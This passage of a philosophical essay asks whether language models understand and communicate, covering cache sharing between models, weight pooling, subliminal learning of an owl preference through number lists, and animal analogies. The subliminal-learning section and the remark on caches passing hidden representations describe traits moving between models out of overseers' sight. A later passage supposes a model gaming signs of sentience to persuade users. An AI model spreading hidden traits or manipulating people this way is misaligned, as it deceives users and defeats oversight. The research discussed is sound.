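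LatentMAS both copies information and communicates it. The receiver has the same weights as the sender, so it would have computed much the same cache if it had read the facts itself. Instead it gets a copy of the results and uses them to answer a question it could otherwise only guess at. On Grice's account, this would not be telling, because software extracts the cache whatever the sender is doing, much as a blood sample gives a doctor information whether or not the patient intends it. Under teleosemantics, the cache can keep its content, because its keys and values still do the job inside the receiver that training selected them for. The case for content is weaker in Cache-to-Cache, because training selected the fuser for improving the receiver's answers, and the fuser may do that without its adjustment representing any information the sender has.

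Caches also leave no transcript that people can read. Pierucci and colleagues worry that representations without a human counterpart could spread between models through caches, though nobody has shown that this has happened.

### Pooling what identical networks learn

Two people can share what they know only by talking, writing or demonstrating. Geoffrey Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, points out that identical digital networks have a much faster method. Thousands of copies can each process different data, then average the changes to their weights:

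new weight = old weight + average of the copies' changes

Copies of a model can pool what they learn by averaging the changes to their weights. Suppose a weight is 0.50 in two copies. One copy's data would raise it by 0.04 and the other's would lower it by 0.02. The average change is +0.01, so both copies continue with 0.51. After the same step for every other weight, each copy has learnt from data that only the other processed. Hinton contrasts this with computers that, like brains, rely on the peculiarities of their own hardware. A younger machine of this kind can acquire an older one's knowledge only by imitating its outputs, which he calls slow and painful. He thinks pooling is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

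Averaging the weights of copied networks works because each weight has the same role in every copy. Two networks that learn separately may do the same job with their parts arranged differently. If a neuron detects edges in one network and colours in the other, averaging the two sets of weights is likely to produce a neuron that does neither well. The problem is far greater for human brains, since no synapse in one person's brain has an exact counterpart in another's.

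When copies of a network average their weights after every step of ordinary gradient descent, the result is the same as if one network had processed all the data in that step. No copy has to interpret anything from another, so "merging" seems a better word for this than "communication". Merging is still relevant to a causal theory of reference. If one copy learns the name "Laika" from a web page, the merged network can continue the name's chain of use, even though the copies never used the name with each other.

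Pooling weights is a little like the way bacteria pass one another genes for antibiotic resistance. A bacterium can acquire a solution that its own ancestors never evolved, and a network can acquire what another network has learnt. The speed of pooling affects how much a network can learn, but whether the network understands any of it is a separate question.

### A preference hidden in numbers

Engineers often train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can acquire a trait of its teacher from data that seem to have nothing to do with it, an effect they named subliminal learning. In one of their experiments, they:

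1. instructed a model to love owls;
2. had it continue lists of numbers;
3. removed any output that was not simply a list of numbers;
4. trained a fresh copy of the original model on the lists;
5. asked the copy for its favourite animal.

The student model named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Students that trained on numbers from a teacher with no favourite animal did not change in this way, so training on numbers was not enough to cause the shift. Putting the owl-loving teacher's lists into a model's prompt, without training on them, did not pass on the preference either.

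Cloud and colleagues mostly failed to get the effect when teacher and student had started from different weights, and they gave a mathematical reason why a shared start should help. A very small network can illustrate it. Suppose that one weight, *w*, affects two outputs:

number output = 10*w*
owl score = 3*w*

The original model has *w* = 1. Making the teacher love owls raises its *w* to 1.2, so its owl score goes from 3 to 3.6 and its number output from 10 to 12. A student that starts at *w* = 1 and trains to output 12 will move towards 1.2, and its owl score will rise although it has never trained on anything about owls. But a student whose numbers depend on a separate weight, *u*, can learn to output 12 by changing *u* alone, which leaves its owl score unchanged. In a real network with billions of weights, the proof guarantees only that, under suitable conditions, a small step of imitation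 will not move the student away from the teacher. It does not guarantee that any particular trait will transfer.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) went further and argued that a shared start is required. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that it is not. They used small models that had only been pretrained, and varied what teacher and student had in common. For each student, they measured how much more probability it gave to the teacher's favourite animal than a matched control did. The table shows how many students gave the animal a higher probability than every control, and the typical gain among those students:

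| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

Every row shows more successes than chance would produce, but the effect was far stronger when teacher and student started from the same model. The strongest transfer between different models often followed training so long that the student's general command of language suffered. Pairs from the same model had no consistent advantage when students learnt from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of from its finished lists.

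Part of the hidden signal is simply how often each number comes first in a teacher's lists. Tang and colleagues made artificial lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. These lists kept between 40% and 92% of the effect in one family of models, but only 5% to 36% in another. In earlier experiments on larger models, shuffling a teacher's numbers across its lists had removed most of the effect, so the arrangement of the numbers seems to matter more in those models.

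It is less certain what the student acquires. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) explains the effect as the student learning to shift its internal activity in roughly the direction that the teacher's instruction does. But *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that experiments with an owl-loving teacher cannot show whether the student acquires the preference or only the concept. A student might name owls only because the concept has become more active. Tang and colleagues found that the animal became much more likely in answers about preferences than in unrelated contexts, which rules out an increase everywhere but does not distinguish liking from association. An experiment with a teacher that hated owls would test that distinction better.

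The numbers carry information about the teacher, since a different favourite would have produced slightly different lists. On Grice's account they are like the spots that mean measles, because nobody means anything by them. Teleosemantics doesn't give them the meaning "owl" either. Training kept the student's changes because they helped it predict numbers, and its new interest in owls was a side effect. In Lewis's game, by contrast, the red card stays in use because it leads the receiver to take an umbrella when it rains. Subliminal learning is therefore better described as partial copying than as communication. Even if an engineer chose the lists to spread the trait, the student would not have read a message in them.

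### A new channel and a new form of understanding

No animal is known to change another's preferences through lists of numbers, and none can send another its internal state while reading. These channels are new, but a new channel need not involve a new kind of understanding. The electric telegraph was new, and people understood telegrams in the same way as letters. Someone who thinks language models understand nothing can also accept every result about caches and say that one system without understanding has passed data to another.

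In the LatentMAS experiment, Qwen3-8B did equally well when it had the facts in words instead of the sender's cache, so whatever grasp of the facts it had did not require the cache. Similarly, the student in the owl experiment could already write about owls before it trained on the lists of numbers. Training on them made it mention owls more often but did not teach it what an owl is.

Stronger evidence would come from an ability that the receiver gained only through the new channel. Suppose one model learns to solve a family of unfamiliar puzzles and sends its internal state to another. The receiver then solves new puzzles of that kind, but fails when it instead gets the best written explanation anyone can devise and as many worked examples as it can use. The internal state of a model that had learned other puzzles would also have to be of no help to the receiver. These results would suggest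 that the channel carried some understanding of the puzzles that words could not convey, though the written explanation might just have been poor.

A system with an unfamiliar form of understanding would not need an unfamiliar channel to communicate. The network that adds by rotation uses an unfamiliar method but gives its answers as ordinary numbers.

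## How much an analogy with animals can show

People who credit language models with understanding point to what models share with humans, such as sensible answers to new questions, while people who deny it point to what models lack, such as a body. Even a long list of similarities or differences may not settle the dispute, because each one matters only if it is relevant to understanding.

### What makes an analogy strong

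In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might well have inhabitants because they resemble the Earth. They orbit the sun and get their light from it, they turn on an axis, and several have moons. Mars has all of these features, but nobody has found any inhabitants there. Reid had little reason to think that moons or rotation had much to do with life.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), Reid's argument illustrates a distinction that the philosopher Mary Hesse drew in the 1960s. Horizontal relations are similarities between two things, such as the fact that both the Earth and Mars have moons. Vertical relations hold within one of them, as they would if the moon had helped to make the Earth habitable. Hesse set three conditions for a good analogy in science:

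1. The two things share observable properties.
2. In the familiar thing, those properties have a causal connection with the further property that one wants to infer.
3. Nobody has shown that the new thing lacks anything essential to that connection.

Physicists developed the theory of heat conduction partly by comparing heat to a flowing fluid. The quantity of a fluid stays the same as it flows. When physicists discovered that this is not true of heat, the comparison failed Hesse's third condition.

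Her second condition may be too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" in his laboratory, including its colour, crooked path and sulphurous smell. Metal points attracted the electrical fluid, so he predicted that they would attract lightning too, although he knew of no causal link between this property and the twelve. The philosopher Paul Bartha's later account allows for such cases. It requires that, in the familiar case, the known similarities have a clear connection of some kind to the predicted one. There must also be reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the new case, so no known difference between the cases can rule it out.

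More similarity does not always make an analogy stronger. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars was warmer, and so less like Antarctica, 3.5 billion years ago, but it was probably a better place for life then, because freezing temperatures make it harder for organisms to survive.

On Bartha's account, someone who infers understanding from a model's good answers has to explain how the two are connected in people, then ask whether that connection could also hold in a language model. We trust a mechanic's answers to new questions about gearboxes, for example, because people can rarely give such answers without grasping how a gearbox works. Someone who infers from a model's lack of a body that it doesn't understand has to show that the connection depends on the body. If perception contributes to understanding by supplying information,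 text might supply the same information. If it contributes by letting an animal check its expectations against what happens, text alone is a poor substitute.

The philosophers Jonathan Birch and Kristin Andrews argue that research on animals can help people judge whether AI systems are sentient, meaning able to feel. Evers, in *To understand sentience in AI first understand it in animals*, replied that they had not sufficiently addressed the change from carbon to silicon. It is fair to ask anyone who argues from animals to machines to address this change. But it could break the connection between behaviour and feeling without breaking the one between behaviour and understanding, so each connection needs its own argument.

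No formula can determine which differences matter. The philosopher John Norton argues that particular facts about the things compared justify each analogy, and Bartha (2020) agrees that there is no universal logic of analogy. In a review of Bartha's book *By Parallel Reasoning*, Easwaran adds that people typically use analogies in areas they don't yet understand well enough for stronger arguments. An analogy can often show only that an idea deserves investigation. Darwin thought that the comparison with animal breeding made natural selection "in some very slight degree, in itself probable", and he relied on the facts that natural selection explained for the rest of his case.

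### Counting the known creatures

The number of known cases matters most if "nothing can understand without F" is an empirical generalisation. An invented calculation can show how much it matters. Start at even odds that F is necessary. If it is, every creature that understands has F. If it isn't, suppose that each independent evolutionary origin of understanding would still show F with probability 0.9, perhaps because F is common or useful. After *n* origins that all show F, Bayes' theorem gives:

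P(F is necessary) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9ⁿ) = 1 / (1 + 0.9ⁿ)

Three origins raise the probability from 50% to only about 58%, and twenty raise it to about 89%. The table gives the results for values other than 0.9.

| Independent origins, all with F | Unnecessary F would appear half the time | Unnecessary F would appear with probability 0.9 | Unnecessary F would always appear |
|---|---|---|---|
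| 1 | 67% | 53% | 50% |
| 3 | 89% | 58% | 50% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 89% | 50% |

The last column applies to features that every living thing has, such as a need for energy. Studying more animals cannot change the estimate for these features, because no animal could be an example of understanding without them, even if such understanding were possible.

A feature that many creatures lack gives better evidence, since it would be a surprising coincidence if all the ones that understand had it. But people usually choose the feature after looking at the known creatures, and someone who searches for shared features is likely to find one whether or not it matters. Suppose understanding had three separate origins, and each had an even chance of having any given irrelevant feature. The chance that all three share that feature is one in eight, so out of twenty such features they would share 2.5 on average.

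A single experiment can show more than any number of ordinary observations. Putting one candle under a jar soon shows that flames need air, which watching a thousand candles burn in the open would not. It is hard to test in the same way whether understanding requires needs, because an animal without needs would be dead. Blindness from birth provides a partial experiment on perception. Many people who have been blind from birth know that orange is more like red than like blue, which they must have learnt largely from what others say. This shows that people can know a good deal about colours without having seen them. It does not show that a creature could understand without any perception, because these people have other senses.

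### Why shared ancestry shrinks the sample

The calculation counts origins because species are not independent. Lizards, bears and people typically have five toes on each foot because they inherited the pattern from a common ancestor. Thousands of five-toed species are therefore poor evidence that walking requires five toes, and beetles walk without toes.

The number of independent origins depends on the trait in question. Mammals, birds and octopuses all solve problems, and they seem to have evolved their large brains separately. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived more than 500 million years ago and was probably something like a worm. Clever problem-solving therefore seems to have three origins. But all three groups inherited the need to eat from much earlier ancestors, so they count as a single case of that trait.

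If the ability is understanding sentences, humans are the only undisputed example. Eight billion speakers then count as one origin, which raises the estimate in the calculation to 53%. Pasti describes a similar obstacle for research on sentience, the "N=1 problem", in *To Understand Sentience in AI, First Understand it in Animals*. Birch and Andrews hope to overcome it by studying animals. A defender of precedent can enlarge the sample by including bees, but must then accept a much weaker kind of understanding, and a rule about bees may not hold for understanding sentences.

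Chimpanzees are closely related to humans, so a chimpanzee's gesture is good evidence of a humanlike mechanism. But because chimpanzees are so similar to humans, they add little support for a rule about every possible mind.

### When the same behaviour is weaker evidence

In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing synthetic drugs as treatments for spasms when one made mice's tails curve into an S. Only morphine had previously had this effect. He guessed that the new drug might also relieve pain, and it did. The curved tails were good evidence of pain relief because nobody had chosen the drug for its effect on tails. If Schaumann had tried thousands of compounds and kept whichever curved tails best, he might well have picked one that did nothing for pain.

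Training a language model on human writing creates a similar problem. It became prominent when Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, suggested that the company's model LaMDA might have feelings. According to Built In's *Testing for Sentience in AI*, such a system may show signs of sentience because it is sentient or because it has learnt how to persuade us. In an *Aeon* essay discussing the case, in a passage that appears in YFile (2023), Birch and Andrews point out that LaMDA's training text contains a lot of information about which descriptions of feelings people find believable. They therefore expect "a form of gaming", in which a system produces the signs that people use as evidence of feelings without having those feelings. The system doesn't need to intend to deceive, because imitating what a human might write is enough.

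Birch and Andrews imagine a model that keeps returning to its own feelings even when someone asks it for advertising copy. A system that was not sentient might also do this, because persuading users that it has feelings could serve many objectives, according to a passage from the essay quoted in LSE (2023). By contrast, Birch says in IEEE Spectrum's *Worry About Sentient AI—Not for the Reasons You Think* that nobody has to worry about whether a mouse knows everything that humans find persuasive.

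The same reasoning applies to tests of understanding. Suppose that understanding yields a certain behaviour with probability 0.9, in animals and models alike. In an animal, a lack of understanding yields it with probability 0.1. In a model that has read millions of examples, a lack of understanding yields it with probability 0.7. The rule for updating is:

new odds = old odds × P(behaviour | understanding) / P(behaviour | no understanding)

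Even odds of understanding become 9 to 1, or 90%, for the animal and 9 to 7, or about 56%, for the model. The two behave identically, and the model is no less likely than the animal to behave this way if it understands. The evidence is weaker for the model only because its behaviour has another good explanation.

However, gaming is a smaller problem for understanding than for feeling. An actor can imitate pain perfectly without being in pain, but nobody can keep answering new sums correctly without some way of working them out. A model can imitate the answers in its training text, so a test becomes more informative as its questions move away from that text. Questions about invented objects and places can bring the 0.7 back down towards 0.1. Ten more familiar questions will not, because whatever explains the first good answer also explains the others.

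Researchers can also compare a model's words with its other behaviour. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *Machine Psychometrics*, observe that a model may write "I may be wrong" while its expressed confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy. Researchers can check this by collecting the answers that the model calls 80% certain and counting how many are right. Being right about 80% of the time on unfamiliar questions is much harder than copying a phrase from text.

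Internal evidence can also help, particularly if interventions show that the model uses a representation to get its answer. In a preliminary study, *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models*, Kaiser and Enderby (2026) asked several models about their own consciousness and checked the answers with classifiers they had trained on the models' internal activations. They found no reliable evidence of self-reported sentience. They aimed to test what a model believes about itself, which could be wrong. Researchers can check understanding more directly, because they can compare a model's representation of a gearbox with a real gearbox.

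### "It understands in its own way"

The claim that a model understands in its own way, so that animal standards don't apply, can't settle these doubts if it fits any answer the model could give. For example, a model might correctly explain how a gearbox works and then answer that removing the main shaft would make no difference. If a defender counts the explanation as understanding and the mistake as alien understanding, the model's answers are no evidence for or against the claim.

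Critics who call talk of alien understanding untestable are right about this defender's version, but a claim about an unfamiliar method can be as testable as any other. The account of the network that adds by rotation, for instance, implied that the network would fail without its dials, and it did. Anyone who claims that a system understands something in its own way should likewise specify what that understanding would let the system do, where the system should fail, and what result would make them give up the claim.

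The psychologist Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, recommends describing a model's abilities in functional terms. Lin would ask which concrete tasks it can reliably perform and what kinds of agency people tacitly attribute to it, instead of whether it understands or merely parrots. This avoids a lot of empty argument, but it doesn't replace the word "understanding", which people use to predict how somebody will do on tasks that nobody has set yet. A list of tasks a model has already performed is useful for predicting performance on new tasks only if we know what connects them.

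### Humans and animals as a starting point

Millière and Rathkopf borrowed the idea of using a human ability as a search template from Boyle's *Disagreement & classification in comparative cognitive science* (2023). Boyle starts from what philosophers call an investigative kind, a group of things that people presume belong together for a reason they have yet to discover.

People first grouped polar bears together because they noticed big white bears in the Arctic and assumed that something united them. Geneticists later explained the grouping by the bears' ancestry and ability to interbreed, and ecologists explained it by their place in the Arctic ecosystem. The two explanations give the same classification for most bears, but different ones for the bears of the ABC islands, which descend from both polar bears and brown bears. These bears are brown and live differently from polar bears, but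 can breed with them. Boyle concludes that they are polar bears for the purposes of genetics but not ecology.

She thinks many disputes about nonhuman minds go wrong because the two sides are classifying for different purposes. For example, researchers disagree about whether rats show empathy when they free a trapped companion. Someone who wants to treat disorders of human empathy will care most about shared biology. Someone who wants to trace the evolution of empathy in our lineage will care about ancestry, and someone who wants to know which conditions produce it will look for similar pressures in unrelated species.

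The same goes for understanding. If a psychologist defines it by its evolutionary history in humans and their relatives, no language model can have it, however well it performs. That answer is correct for her purpose, but it doesn't help a traveller who wants to know whether a model's directions will still be right after a road closes. On Boyle's approach, some answers are still better than others, because for any given purpose, some ways of classifying abilities lead to better predictions and explanations.

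Comparisons with animals can also change what we think about humans. Psychologists have long tested animals for insight, the sudden solution of a problem after getting stuck, which in people often comes with an "aha!" feeling. In the 1980s Robert Epstein explained apparently insightful behaviour in pigeons by simpler associative learning, then applied the same approach to people in a classic test of insight. Some researchers now think the "aha!" feeling accompanies various ways of solving problems and may have no special mechanism behind it. Human understanding may likewise be several abilities that usually occur together in people but could occur separately in machines.

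Boyle admits that it is hard to specify in advance which nonhuman abilities should count, but she says a revised category must still include the familiar human cases, or we have changed the subject. Millière and Rathkopf expect that research on models may eventually lead to new categories designed to explain the strengths and weaknesses of machines. Such categories could be very useful, but anyone who calls one of them "understanding" would still have to show what it has in common with human understanding.

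### The case for caution

People attribute minds to things very easily. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes a classic animation in which viewers saw pursuit, fear and escape in the movements of triangles and circles. The psychologist Justin Barrett has suggested that this tendency evolved because mistaking a predator for a bush can be fatal, while the opposite mistake does little harm. The review coins the term "linguistic pareidolia" for perceiving a mind behind fluent text, by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. People may do this even when they know the text comes from a computer.

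By the earlier calculation, the impression that a fluent model has a mind should hardly change anyone's estimate of whether it does, because the model is likely to give that impression either way. Cappelen and Dever object that the impression quickly faded when people talked to ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, but persists with current models. The review answers that improved performance may just strengthen the illusion. Both points are reasonable. A long and varied conversation tests more than a short one, but how strongly people feel that they are talking to somebody is a poor measure of what the conversation has shown.

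Caution is therefore justified about impressions, and about inferring a whole mind from one ability. A model that understands gearboxes need not have beliefs about itself or feelings about gearboxes. But caution does not justify ignoring a result that would be unlikely if the model lacked the ability. The evidence needed also depends on what someone plans to do with the answer. A researcher choosing what to study next can act on a 60% chance that a model understands street plans, but an ambulance service should require a much higher chance.

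### A map that a model has only read about

Someone might claim that a language model understands the map of a town it has only read about. The town is invented, and its streets form a complete grid. The model reads that the library is two blocks north of the station, the bakery is three blocks east of the library, and the school is two blocks south of the bakery. A visitor at the school wants to get to the station. The shortest route is three blocks west, which the description implies but never states. If one of those three blocks is closed, the shortest route becomes five blocks.

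Bartha's account requires a connection between such answers and understanding in the familiar cases. In an experiment published in 1930, Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik let rats wander through a maze for ten days without food at the end. When food appeared there, the rats soon made as few mistakes as rats that had found food there all along. Tolman later explained such results by a "cognitive map", an internal layout that an animal can use once it has a reason to go somewhere. People who know a town can likewise plan routes they have never taken. The connection is that an internal layout can be used to plan many new routes, which is not possible with a memorised list of turns for a single route.

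The analogy gives a reason to test whether the same connection holds in a language model, but it shows little more than that. The description contains the spatial relations that a layout needs, so the connection can't be ruled out in advance. The most serious difference is that rats learn a maze by moving through it, while the model is given a description. People can learn a town from a description, but only after years of walking around other places, which may be how they came to understand "north" and "block".

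| Finding | Effect on confidence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives a correct route across Paris | Raises it slightly | Its training text probably contains many such routes |
| It gives correct new routes in a thousand invented towns | Raises it a lot | It cannot have memorised the answers |
| It fails when the same facts appear in a different order | Lowers it | The map is the same and only the wording has changed |
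| It fails on large towns unless it can write down its steps | Lowers it slightly | It may have the ability but too little room to use it |
| Its internal states match the layout, but changing them has no effect | Hardly changes it | The model may not use them |
| Moving the library in its internal layout changes every route to the library accordingly | Raises it a lot | One representation supports many answers |
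| It writes a charming account of a walk to the bakery | Hardly changes it | Such accounts are common in its training text |

We can apply the earlier figures to the first two findings. The route across Paris raises the probability that the model understands such maps from 50% to 56%. If the model would succeed in the invented towns with probability 0.9 if it understands such maps and 0.1 if it doesn't, success there raises the estimate to 92%, and failure lowers it to about 13%. This calculation assumes that the two tests are independent given whether the model understands, which is only roughly true.

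A sceptic might say that the model merely adds and subtracts blocks. That is a good way to use a map of a complete grid, but it isn't enough for every town. If a river with a single bridge ran between the school and the station, a model that only added and subtracted blocks would send the visitor through the water, while one with a usable layout would send her to the bridge.

The map example also lets us give "it understands in its own way" a definite meaning. Perhaps the model stores which places connect to which, as an underground railway map does, but not how the town is laid out. If so, it should find routes well, even across the river. But it should do badly at judging which of two places is closer in a straight line, and it should fail to notice when a description could not fit on flat paper. If it did well on those tasks too, we would have to reject this account.

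An enactivist could still object that the model doesn't need to get anywhere, whereas the rats had needs even on days when the maze contained no food. If she means that needs affect what a creature can do with a map, she should be able to name a task that the model will fail.

Someone who thinks the model lacks a connection between words and places can propose a clearer test, which is to build the town, give the model control of a robot with a camera, and ask it to take the robot from the school to the station. If the model gives visitors correct directions but cannot steer the robot to the station, it understands the plan of the town without being able to match it to the streets.
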